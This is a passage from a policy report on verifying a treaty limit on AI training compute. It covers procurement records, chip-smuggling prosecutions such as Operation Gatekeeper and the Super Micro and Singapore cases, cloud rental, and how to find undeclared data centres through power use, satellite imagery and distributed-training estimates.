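If chips are missing from a count, the investigator knows their serial numbers and who last held them, and can then check the paperwork. A sale of AI servers across a border produces about ten documents, written separately by the seller, the buyer, banks, carriers and customs officers. A dishonest buyer can falsify its own documents but has less control over the rest. Most public evidence on how investigators use such records comes from export-control cases. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and American and Singaporean prosecutors have accused companies of lying about who would receive them.

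### The documents of one lawful purchase

Suppose the operator of the example site buys 64 more servers, with 512 chips in total, from a maker abroad. At an assumed $300,000 per server, the order costs $19.2 million. The order would normally produce these documents.

| Document | Written by | What it records | What it should agree with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Seller | Model, quantity, price | The order |
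| Order | Buyer | What to send, and where | The quotation and the size of the buyer's business |
| End-user statement | Buyer | Who will use the servers, where and for what | Company registers, and the lease and power contract for the address |
| Invoice and packing list | Seller | Price, serial numbers, boxes, weight | The order and the shipment |
| Payment record | Banks | Who paid, from which account and when | The invoice and the buyer's name |
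| Export declaration | Exporter | Type of goods, value, destination | The invoice and the customs entry |
| Bill of lading (sea) or air waybill | Carrier | Boxes, weight, route, receiver | The packing list and the delivery address |
| Customs entry | Importer | Type of goods, value and origin on arrival | The export declaration |
| Installation record | Data centre | Serial number and position of each server | The packing list |
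| Warranty and support requests | Buyer | Serial number and location of a faulty part | The installation record |

An investigator could reconcile them in this order:

1. Follow every serial number on the packing list to a rack. All 64 servers should appear in the installation record.
2. Follow the money backwards. The $19.2 million should have come from the operator's account, and it is worth looking one payment further back to see who funded that account.
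3. Compare the weights. If a packed server weighs 160 kilograms, 64 of them weigh 10.2 tonnes, whatever the customs form calls them.
4. Put the dates in order. Goods can't clear customs before the carrier has collected them.
5. Check that the site can run the servers. Another 512 chips need about 0.7 megawatts, which should appear in the electricity contract and later in the bills.

Suppose the invoice, the waybill and the customs entry all list 64 servers, but the installation record lists 40. The other 24 may be in a storeroom waiting for racks, and the investigator can ask to see them. If they aren't there, 192 chips are missing, at eight per server. That would be enough to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about five months.

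Matching documents are weak evidence if one person wrote them all. A buyer who invents an end user will put the same name on the order, the end-user statement and the import papers. Banks, carriers and electricity companies keep records for their own billing and usually have no reason to support the buyer's story. The inspector should get copies directly from them, because the buyer could forge any copies he supplied himself.

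### Warning signs and what they are worth

Some purchases deserve a closer look before anyone has found a discrepancy.

| Sign | Why it matters | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new company places a very large order | It may be buying for someone else | New cloud companies also start with large orders |
| Several buyers have the same hidden owner | Their small orders may really be one large one | An ordinary group of companies |
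| The address has too little power or space | The servers can't run there | A warehouse used before installation |
| The papers describe the goods vaguely or wrongly | Customs officers may not notice restricted goods | A clerk's mistake |
| Somebody else pays | The payer may be the real buyer | A parent company or a lender |
| The goods take a roundabout route | Each stop is a chance to change boxes or papers | Cheaper freight, or a regional warehouse |
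| The chips never need support | The user may not want the maker to know who has them | The owner does its own repairs |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export agency, has long published a list of "red flags" for exporters, including a freight company named as the final destination and a customer who declines routine installation or maintenance. The agency's 2025 guidance for AI chips also covers whether the receiving data centre has enough power, cooling and space.

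One sign alone is weak evidence because honest buyers far outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 buyers are diverting chips, and a certain sign appears in 60% of dishonest buyers and 5% of honest ones. It would flag six dishonest buyers and about 50 honest ones, so only about one flagged buyer in nine would be guilty. If an investigator required two independent signs with the same rates, about four dishonest buyers and two or three honest ones would remain. In practice, the signs are not independent, since a young company, for example, is also more likely to have a small office and to rely on a backer to pay its bills.

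The lack of support requests is easier to judge, because chips fail at a fairly predictable rate. If 5% of chips fail in a year, the 512 new ones should produce about 26 faults, and the chance of no faults is practically zero. A batch of 64 chips has about a 4% chance of a year without a fault, and a single server has a 66% chance. A lack of requests is therefore suspicious only for large batches, and only if the owner would normally send faulty parts back to the maker. Nvidia told The Wire China that it doesn't support or repair restricted products, so a smuggler's customer has good reason not to request support.

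### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, American prosecutors made public an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. He and the company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

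The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court papers. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo, a computer maker based in Beijing and North Carolina. His first order was for 60 circuit boards, each with room for eight H100s, and came to $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States. In November 2024, a courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong, with little difficulty. If every board was full, the order contained 480 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in two months.

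The second order left a clear trace in the bank records. On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips, which he said were for an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo would have seen only a payment from its own customer, but an investigator with Hao Global's bank statements could have seen that the money came from a company the order didn't mention.

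Agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security detained the first part of that order in Atlanta in February 2025, about four months after the scheme began. The smuggling continued by another route. Prosecutors allege that workers in warehouses around New York covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and that the export papers listed the chips as adapters or generic computer parts. In early May, agents received information about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and removed the chips. According to the criminal complaints, the group thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account.

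Hsu's plea covers only his own conduct and his company's. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Prosecutors accuse two other men of organising the relabelling and of sending a team to inspect the detained chips. Both had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial when The Wire China published its account in March 2026.

Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes of this kind are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that leading developers need. That would be reassuring if a treaty set its limit at 10^27 FLOP, but if the limit were 10^25, 7,000 chips would be enough for two forbidden 90-day runs at the same time.

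### Finding the owner behind the buyer

On paper, one person owned all of Fortune Global. The Wire China found that someone had set up the company's website with an email address belonging to Shengda, a logistics company in mainland China. A supplier of Fortune Global had also described it in regulatory filings as Shengda's subsidiary. Shengda did not respond to questions. Neither clue proves ownership, but they came from separate sources. An investigator with legal powers could ask who controlled Fortune Global's bank account.

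Ownership shows which orders belong together. Ten companies that each buy 40 eight-chip servers may not attract much attention, but together they would have 3,200 chips, almost enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The investigator starts with company registers and looks for shared directors, addresses, telephone numbers, web domains and lenders. Gao and Low, in *Singapore man accused of chip fraud wields global connections*, found from Singapore's register that the main defendant there owned or helped to manage at least 15 firms. Such a link is only a lead, because thousands of unrelated companies may use the same agent's office as their registered address.

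Avellar recommends that exporters use software to search corporate filings for links to restricted companies before they sell. They could also check whether the declared use fits the customer's business. The mismatch was crude in a Florida case in which prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The company involved was called Janford Realtor, but Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, reports that it sold no property and exported 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand.

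These searches help before a sale, but Avellar notes that they can't monitor what happens afterwards. A buyer with a genuine business and a known owner may still pass its chips on. A CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The investigator therefore has to ask each new holder for the same documents.

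### Dummy servers

In a much larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be the end user. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, at least $510 million worth went to China in unmarked boxes between late April and mid-May 2025. The FBI referred to hundreds of servers, which would hold several thousand chips at eight per server.

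The maker's compliance staff became suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that they held back shipments and started audits as the orders grew. The co-founder and the manager allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. The manager also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space.

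Prosecutors allege that when the auditors came in August 2025, they saw dummy servers, non-working replicas that the defendants had set up by the thousands at the buyer's warehouses. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, the contractor and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas. A surveillance camera recorded them.

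A test that required each server to switch on and sign a reply, like the one in the on-site count, should have exposed the replicas. The buyer's electricity records could have exposed them without a visit. At an assumed $500,000 per eight-chip server, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 servers with 40,000 chips, which would need about 56 megawatts. A lease can list that much capacity, but the local electricity company would know whether it had supplied the power.

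The buyer could say that the servers were still in storage, but leaving them idle would be very expensive. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 40,000 idle chips lose about $700 million in rent a year. An auditor who found thousands of new servers still in boxes months after delivery should ask to see the power contract and the network equipment, and ask which customers are waiting to use the servers.

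The Justice Department announced the charges without explaining how it had learned of the scheme. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, almost two and a half years before anyone faced charges.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the manager has not appeared in court. Sun's plea doesn't prove the case against either of them. Super Micro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

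### Singapore's server-fraud case

Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) describes charges over an alleged conspiracy at a company called Aperia International to deceive its server suppliers. Its chief executive, head of sales and chief financial officer allegedly told Dell between November 2023 and February 2025 that Aperia would be the end user of servers it bought. Later charges extend the allegation to Super Micro and the Taiwanese maker Asus, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. A false end-user statement can be a crime by itself, so prosecutors can focus on what the company told its suppliers, which is easier to document than where each server ended up.

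An anonymous tip exposed the sales about 15 months after the first alleged false statement. The police began investigating 22 people and companies in February 2025. They found that servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, which may not have been the final destination.

Malay Mail (2025), citing Channel News Asia, reported early estimates that the transactions were worth $390 million. The most specific quantity came out in November 2026, when prosecutors charged the director of a company called Superphi. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Superphi and a second company allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. If each server held eight AI chips, the total would be 7,336 chips, more than twice as many as a 10^25 FLOP training run would need to finish in 90 days.

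Singapore's AI chip fraud investigation shows that reconciling records across borders can take months. Months after the first charges, prosecutors asked for another adjournment because police still had to review new documents and wait for replies from abroad, according to The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*. Singapore also sought information about Super Micro to compare with its own investigators' findings.

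By 13 November 2026, five people and six companies faced charges, and none had been convicted. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that the former chief executive and the three Aperia companies are contesting every charge. The former chief executive also faces money-laundering charges over a house he allegedly bought with more than S$38 million from the sales. Property purchases leave records that investigators may find easier to obtain than a foreign company's shipping files.

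### An order that the sellers stopped

Another American case shows what an alert seller can do. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, a man claiming to act for a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, 600 of which contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

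That month, while discussing a compliance review, he asked the seller to copy two associates on the emails. The seller noticed that one of them had a company based in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chip's maker then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. The sale collapsed, as did a later attempt to buy 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company.

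A seller and a chip maker stopped the order. The seller compared the certificate with the people actually conducting the business, and the chip maker made its own inquiries, even after the buyer had paid a large deposit. Prosecutors did not charge the three men until March 2026, two years later, and the accusations remain unproved.

Lenovo had also received assurances from Hsu, including one about a Thai end user. The company told The Wire China that Hsu had falsified his identity and paperwork, and that Lenovo had cooperated with the authorities. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, replied that the question was whether Lenovo should have checked more thoroughly. A chip maker usually sells to a server maker, not to the final user, so it can miss a diversion even if its own checks are good. A treaty should therefore make every seller in the chain responsible for checking the next buyer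 and keeping the evidence.

### What else a buyer should have bought

Chips need other equipment to run, so an inspector can also check purchase records for that equipment. The 3,215 chips in the base-case run fill 402 servers. A full-capacity training network for them would need about 100 first-level switches, each with 32 cables down to the servers and 32 up to the next level of switches, for a total of 6,430 cables. If every cable were optical fibre, the buyer would also need nearly 13,000 optical modules, one for each end of each cable. The site would draw 4.5 megawatts, so it would need transformers of that capacity and cooling equipment that can remove the same amount of heat.

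| What the records show | What it might mean | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 402 servers and no switches | The buyer passed the servers on, or runs each one separately | The network plan and the installation record |
| 40 servers and 100 switches | More servers came from another supplier | Every server invoice, and a site visit |
| Switches and optics, but no servers | A telecoms company, or a cluster whose chips are missing from the books | The customer list |
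| 5 megawatts of new cooling in an empty warehouse | A data centre in preparation | The planned use and the chip orders |

Switches and optical modules are better evidence than transformers and cooling equipment, which factories, hospitals and cold stores also buy at that size. But fast network equipment has uses outside AI too. Buying few switches doesn't rule out a run, because the buyer may reuse equipment from an existing cluster, and low-communication training needs much less network capacity. These records are most useful for comparing the number of chips bought with the amount of supporting equipment. If a buyer has bought chips with almost none of the usual equipment, or the equipment with almost no chips, the investigator has a specific mismatch to look into.

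### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that rents chips from a cloud provider doesn't appear in shipping records. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe remote access as the easiest route for companies that can't buy restricted chips. They cite reports that users linked to China hid their identities behind intermediaries in countries with permissive rules. They add that cloud providers already meter use for billing and can cut off a customer immediately, so rented chips may be easier to supervise than exported ones.

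The bill is probably the best document here. Under the base assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, whether the customer finishes in a month or a year. That costs about $14 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If a new customer with no visible business has a bill of that size, an inspector should ask who owns the company, who pays the bill and what the chips are running.

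A customer can also divide its work. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted estimated that if an operator could split a run across ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the provider would have to look at every customer that used 10^24, which would bring many more honest users under scrutiny, including universities and small companies. To find accounts that belong to the same customer, the provider would compare payment details, identities and times of access. It would also have to share some of that information with other providers, because the customer may have accounts with more than one company.

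The parts of a training run split across several accounts still have to exchange gradients or averaged parameters, so accounts that appear unrelated would send each other data. That would be a useful sign, though a company that stores its data with one provider and runs its models with another also produces this kind of traffic. If the provider is helping the customer, its records are no more reliable than a seller's own audit, so a treaty inspector would need to compare the bills with the site's power and chip readings.

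At the start of 2026, American law did not clearly cover remote access to chips. Tang and Tran describe a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that had passed the House of Representatives and would extend export controls to cloud services. Licences for selling H200s to China already require the seller to identify remote users, so controls on chip sales have begun to cover rented access too.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers move

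Dennis adds up the sums in four American cases since November 2025 and gets about $974 million. At the roughly $23,000 per chip that Hsu agreed to pay, that would be some 42,000 chips. The total isn't a reliable minimum, because it includes attempted exports, values the Florida case by the money received, and consists mostly of allegations. The price per chip also varied with the model and whether the chips came in complete servers.

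The campaign group cited in the previous section estimated that 140,000 chips were diverted to China in 2024 alone. The four cases cover two or three years and account for less than a third of that number. Either most smuggling escapes prosecution or the estimate is too high. The cases can't show which, because prosecutors can count only what they have found. New cases keep appearing. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged a California man over more than $300 million worth of servers that allegedly passed through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Dennis's total already includes that case, but not the indictment of nine people in Taiwan a month earlier. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports both.

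Serial numbers would allow a better estimate. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An inspectorate could do the same with two independent lists of diverted chips:

total ≈ first list × second list / number on both lists

Suppose an inspector finds 600 diverted serial numbers in adverts for second-hand chips and 500 in repair requests, with 15 on both lists. The estimated total number of diverted chips is 600 × 500 / 15, or 20,000. With 10 on both lists, it would be 30,000, so a small overlap leaves a lot of uncertainty. The formula also misses chips that could never appear on either list, such as those in a secret government cluster, and these may be the most important ones for a treaty.

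### The American agency and its budget

Avellar reports that the government requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security for the 2027 financial year, but expects the agency would still be short of resources. The Wire China describes a steady loss of staff since the start of 2025. Operation Gatekeeper depended on luck as well as agents' work, since the agency stopped one shipment in Atlanta but needed outside information to find the warehouse.

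Heim argues that stopping all smuggling would not be worth the cost. A treaty inspectorate can tolerate fewer misses, because one undetected cluster may be enough to breach the treaty. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the first shipment in the Gatekeeper case would be enough to exceed it.

Punishment may not deter much. In June 2026, a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips unlawfully (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Conspiring to break the export-control law carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, but a government that arranged the purchase could promise a buyer money and protection.

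### Customs statistics and the nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors already combine trade records with their own accounts. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency extra information and access, states report their exports of certain nuclear equipment every quarter. If the agency asks, the importing state must confirm what it received. The agency can then compare the two reports with what the importing state has declared about its nuclear programme. Companies in some countries also voluntarily pass on suspicious purchase enquiries, which can reveal an attempt to buy equipment even if no sale took place.

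An AI agreement could copy this system directly. The exporting state would report the model, serial numbers and recipient of every shipment, and the importing state would confirm its arrival and location. If the exporting state reported 5,000 chips and the importing state confirmed 4,600, an inspector could use the serial numbers to identify the missing 400.

Ordinary customs statistics are a poor substitute for procurement records. They group AI servers with other computers and record value more reliably than the number of chips. Import values, unlike export values, usually include freight and insurance, so two honest countries will report different values for the same shipment. Goods that stop in a third country may appear as an export to one place and an import from another. A large gap between two countries' figures may justify a closer look, but an inspector can't identify a missing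 server from it.

Company accounts can also mislead investigators about where chips went. In early 2025, after US lawmakers questioned how many Nvidia chips were going through Singapore, a Singaporean minister said that chips physically delivered there made up less than 1% of the company's revenue. According to AsiaOne, he explained that the rest of the revenue billed to Singaporean businesses involved no shipment into the country. An investigator who treated the billing address as the destination would look for hundreds of thousands of chips in the wrong place.

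The nuclear system also has an easier task because much of the equipment on its list has few civilian uses and few makers. With AI servers, a hospital or bank may have a good reason to buy one.

### From an illegal purchase to an illegal run

None of these cases establishes what anyone did with the chips. Hsu pleaded guilty to breaking export law, and his guilt did not depend on how the buyer used them. The Wire China mentions a Reuters report in which an unnamed American official claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained a model on restricted chips. Even if that is true, the training itself broke no international limit. To show that a run took place, an investigator would need power readings, logs or traffic records from the site where the chips ended up.

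A forbidden run doesn't need smuggled chips either. In January 2026, the United States began considering licences for H200 sales to China case by case. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, far more than any estimate of smuggling given here. Those chips could complete about 300 simultaneous runs of 10^25 FLOP each in 90 days, and every chip could have a valid licence and flawless paperwork. An inspector therefore has to track lawful purchases as carefully as suspicious ones.

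An investigator can do least when the buyer's government is involved. In the cases so far, prosecutors could search companies, obtain bank records and arrest people on their own territory. A state that wanted to hide a cluster could issue false customs entries, close its company register to foreigners and refuse to question its own officials. Tang and Tran already consider end use inside China very difficult to verify, because buyers can move chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. If a state makes its own chips, there may be no foreign seller, carrier or bank with records to check.

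A treaty could require each state to keep procurement records and hand them over, and could treat a refusal as a reason for inspection. If a state refused, the inspector would still have the documents held abroad, including chipmakers' sales lists, carriers' receipts and records of payments through foreign banks. For chips made and used inside one country, the inspector would have to rely on the factory's production count instead.

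## Finding sites that nobody declared

When records can't show where the missing chips are, an inspector has to look for the building where they are running. Chips use electricity, and almost all of it leaves the building as heat, which makes a large site hard to conceal. A small site is easy to mistake for something else, and an operator could spread a training run over many small sites to avoid detection.

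### The electricity supply

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, an undeclared 100-megawatt data centre would hold about 71,000 chips and could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in four days. A 5-megawatt site would hold about 3,600 chips and need 81 days.

The larger site would normally have its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage of power from the grid. The electricity company has to plan for that much demand and order the transformers, so an inspector with access to its files could learn of the site well before the chips arrive. A 5-megawatt site may need no new equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, supplied xAI's Colossus data centre. An existing substation provided 8 megawatts, which would have been enough for a covert 5-megawatt site, and a new one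 provided 142.

Once the chips are running, their pattern of electricity use is a clue. Most factories use less power at night and at weekends, while a training run draws nearly the same power for weeks. A 5-megawatt site running all year uses 43,800 megawatt-hours, which costs about $3.5 million at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. An inspector could ask the electricity company for a list of customers with large, steady loads and no business that explains them. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so most customers on the list would be legitimate.

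An operator can avoid the grid by generating its own power, usually with gas turbines. In the United States, turbines need an air-quality permit, which often lists their model and capacity. Cleanview, a data company, used such permits and satellite images to study 59 data-centre projects with their own generators. An inspector can also compare a permit with what is on the site. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines at its Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones.

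If the state itself is hiding the site, it can withhold or falsify permits and utility records. An inspector would then need evidence that doesn't depend on the state's help.

### Photographs and heat

In satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or better, an analyst can look for three kinds of equipment around a large, flat-roofed building:

- cooling units, which are boxes or towers with fans on top
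- backup generators, which are plain rectangular boxes in rows along the walls
- a substation, which is usually an open yard of transformers and cables

A building of the same size that has lorries and loading bays around it but none of this equipment is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centres, relies on the same three features in its *Methodology* but warns that they vary. Chinese substations are often indoors, for example, and Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

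The best time to look for an undeclared site is during construction. The large sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists followed one such project at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 showed fenced construction yards five months before the developer announced the site. In April 2025, the developer said the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations.

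Before the roof goes on, an analyst may be able to estimate from the foundations how many rows of racks a building will hold. After that, the outside changes little. If an operator moves chips into an existing building, the analyst has no construction to watch.

Photographs show what someone has built but seldom whether it is working. Thermal infrared cameras could help, because chillers and transformers warm up in use. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data centre has started operating. An inspector who can't get permission to fly a drone would need thermal images from a satellite. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, so a cooling fan 5.5 metres across would cover only about two pixels. A warm roof also wouldn't be enough to identify a data centre, because other buildings, such as bakeries, have them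 too. The Federation still treats thermal imaging of data centres from space as future research.

### A 5-megawatt site and a 100-megawatt site

| | 5 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 3,600 | About 71,000 |
| Time to complete 10^25 FLOP | 81 days | 4 days |
| Grid connection | An ordinary industrial supply | Its own substation |
| Backup generators, at an assumed 2.5 megawatts each | 2 | 40 |
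| Cooling | A few units on a roof | Long rows of chillers, or large towers |
| Building | Part of an existing one | A new hall or a group of halls |
| What it could be mistaken for | A cold store, hospital, telephone exchange or small factory | A warehouse, large factory, ordinary cloud data centre or cryptocurrency mine |

Further checks can rule out some other kinds of site. A cold store uses more power in summer, and a factory receives raw materials. A cryptocurrency mine is harder to rule out from outside because, like a data centre, it turns a steady supply of electricity into heat, so somebody has to go in and look at the machines.

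The smaller site can be very compact. The developer at Ajman planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each on 100,000 square metres, or 5,000 square metres per hall. But a modern AI rack draws over 100 kilowatts and stands on about half a square metre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fifty such racks would use all 5 megawatts, and with room for cooling and access they would fit on one floor of an office building.

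### Knowing where to point the satellite

Analysts mostly use imagery to study sites they have already heard about. Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, then buys images of them. In September 2026, its database held 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

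The missing half isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, covers the United States best, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. An inspectorate with national registers would start from a much fuller list. But a covert operator won't announce its site, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even a very large data centre from scratch, because the buildings may look too ordinary.

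Searching a whole country would also be expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million, and analysts would then have to examine all the images.

A clue to the location makes the search practical. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at another Amazon site. A treaty inspector could get a similar clue from the last delivery address of a missing shipment or from an unexplained load on the power grid.

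### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. The researchers identify the type of unit, count the units and fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power used by the servers and their network. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

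At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Across all sites, they expect 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If they estimate 100 megawatts, the true value is usually between 71 and 140. That is precise enough for an inspector, because even a 71-megawatt site could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in less than a week.

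The largest errors come from misreading the equipment. When Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Estimating the number of chips adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.2 kilowatts each. The same power could support nearly twice as much computing, depending on whose chips a site uses. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts can't easily extract the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. Epoch AI's results weaken the objection about power at large sites, but analysts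 usually need another source to identify the type of chip.

None of this helps much with a 5-megawatt site. Each of the Omaha fans handles about 15 megawatts of heat, three times what the whole site would produce. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss data centres below 100 megawatts, and that together these could add up to a significant amount of computing.

### Undeclared rooms in declared buildings

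An operator could also hide chips inside a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues list this separately from standalone sites. It calls for a different kind of search, because inspectors can walk through the building with its plans in hand. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they compare a plant with the design its owner submitted.

The operator can supply the plans, but an independent copy is better. Permit applications sometimes include blueprints, and old satellite images may show the foundations as the builders laid them. The inspector would then:

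1. Measure the outside of the building, add up the rooms and walls on the plan, and account for any difference.
2. Measure the rooms, and look for doors and corridors that aren't on the plan.
3. Follow every circuit from the main switchboard, and every cooling pipe, to a declared use.
4. If something still doesn't fit, have the operator switch off the declared servers and read the power meters again.

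Suppose the example site draws 6.3 megawatts with every declared chip working, when it should draw 5.7. The extra 0.6 megawatts might go to cooling on a hot day, but it could also power about 430 undeclared chips, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 67 days.

Those chips would fit in six modern racks, in a room the size of a garage. An inspector with a tape measure could easily overlook a room that small in a building of several thousand square metres. Its electricity use and cooling are harder to hide. With the declared servers off, the site should use little more power than its lights, offices and pumps need, and the inspector could trace a remaining load of 0.6 megawatts along its cable to the room. The meters have to cover the generators and batteries as well as the grid connection. Switching off a commercial service costs the operator money, so the inspector should save this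 test for discrepancies that simpler checks can't explain.

### Training spread over many small sites

An operator may not need a large building. In low-communication training, groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally, so the groups can be in different towns and use ordinary internet connections. A site at the MIRI draft's registration limit of 16 H100s would draw about 22 kilowatts, too little for any satellite or grid survey to pick out.

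In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman simulated how far a well-funded operator could get this way. Rahman works at MIRI, so he was testing his own institute's proposal. He assumed that every site stayed below the limit, had a consumer-grade connection, and could run for up to 740 days.

The time limit comes from the idea that a very long run is wasteful if a later one with better chips, better software and more money would overtake it. The longest run worth starting is:

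T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly logarithmic growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At present rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumed that a treaty would cut growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which makes T 740 days. The agreement would make long, slow covert runs more worthwhile by slowing progress.

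The simulation makes two deductions from the raw number of operations. The first covers the losses from training in separate places, which arise mainly because averaging many copies that have drifted apart gives a worse correction than training them together. Rahman uses the figure left after this first deduction, which is the amount of computing a single cluster would have needed, to decide whether a run has passed a limit. The second deduction covers model size, because a small site has too little memory for a large model and the operator therefore trains a smaller one on far more text than is efficient.

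| Limit passed | Rule with that limit | Hardware cost | Worth after the adjustment for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft (ban) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act (safety duties) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 (transparency duties) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The most expensive run would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in one place with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly that much computing. On this report's base assumptions, about 820 chips in a single cluster could do the same in 740 days. At about $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, they would cost $41 million. The operator would pay about 90 times that to avoid registration.

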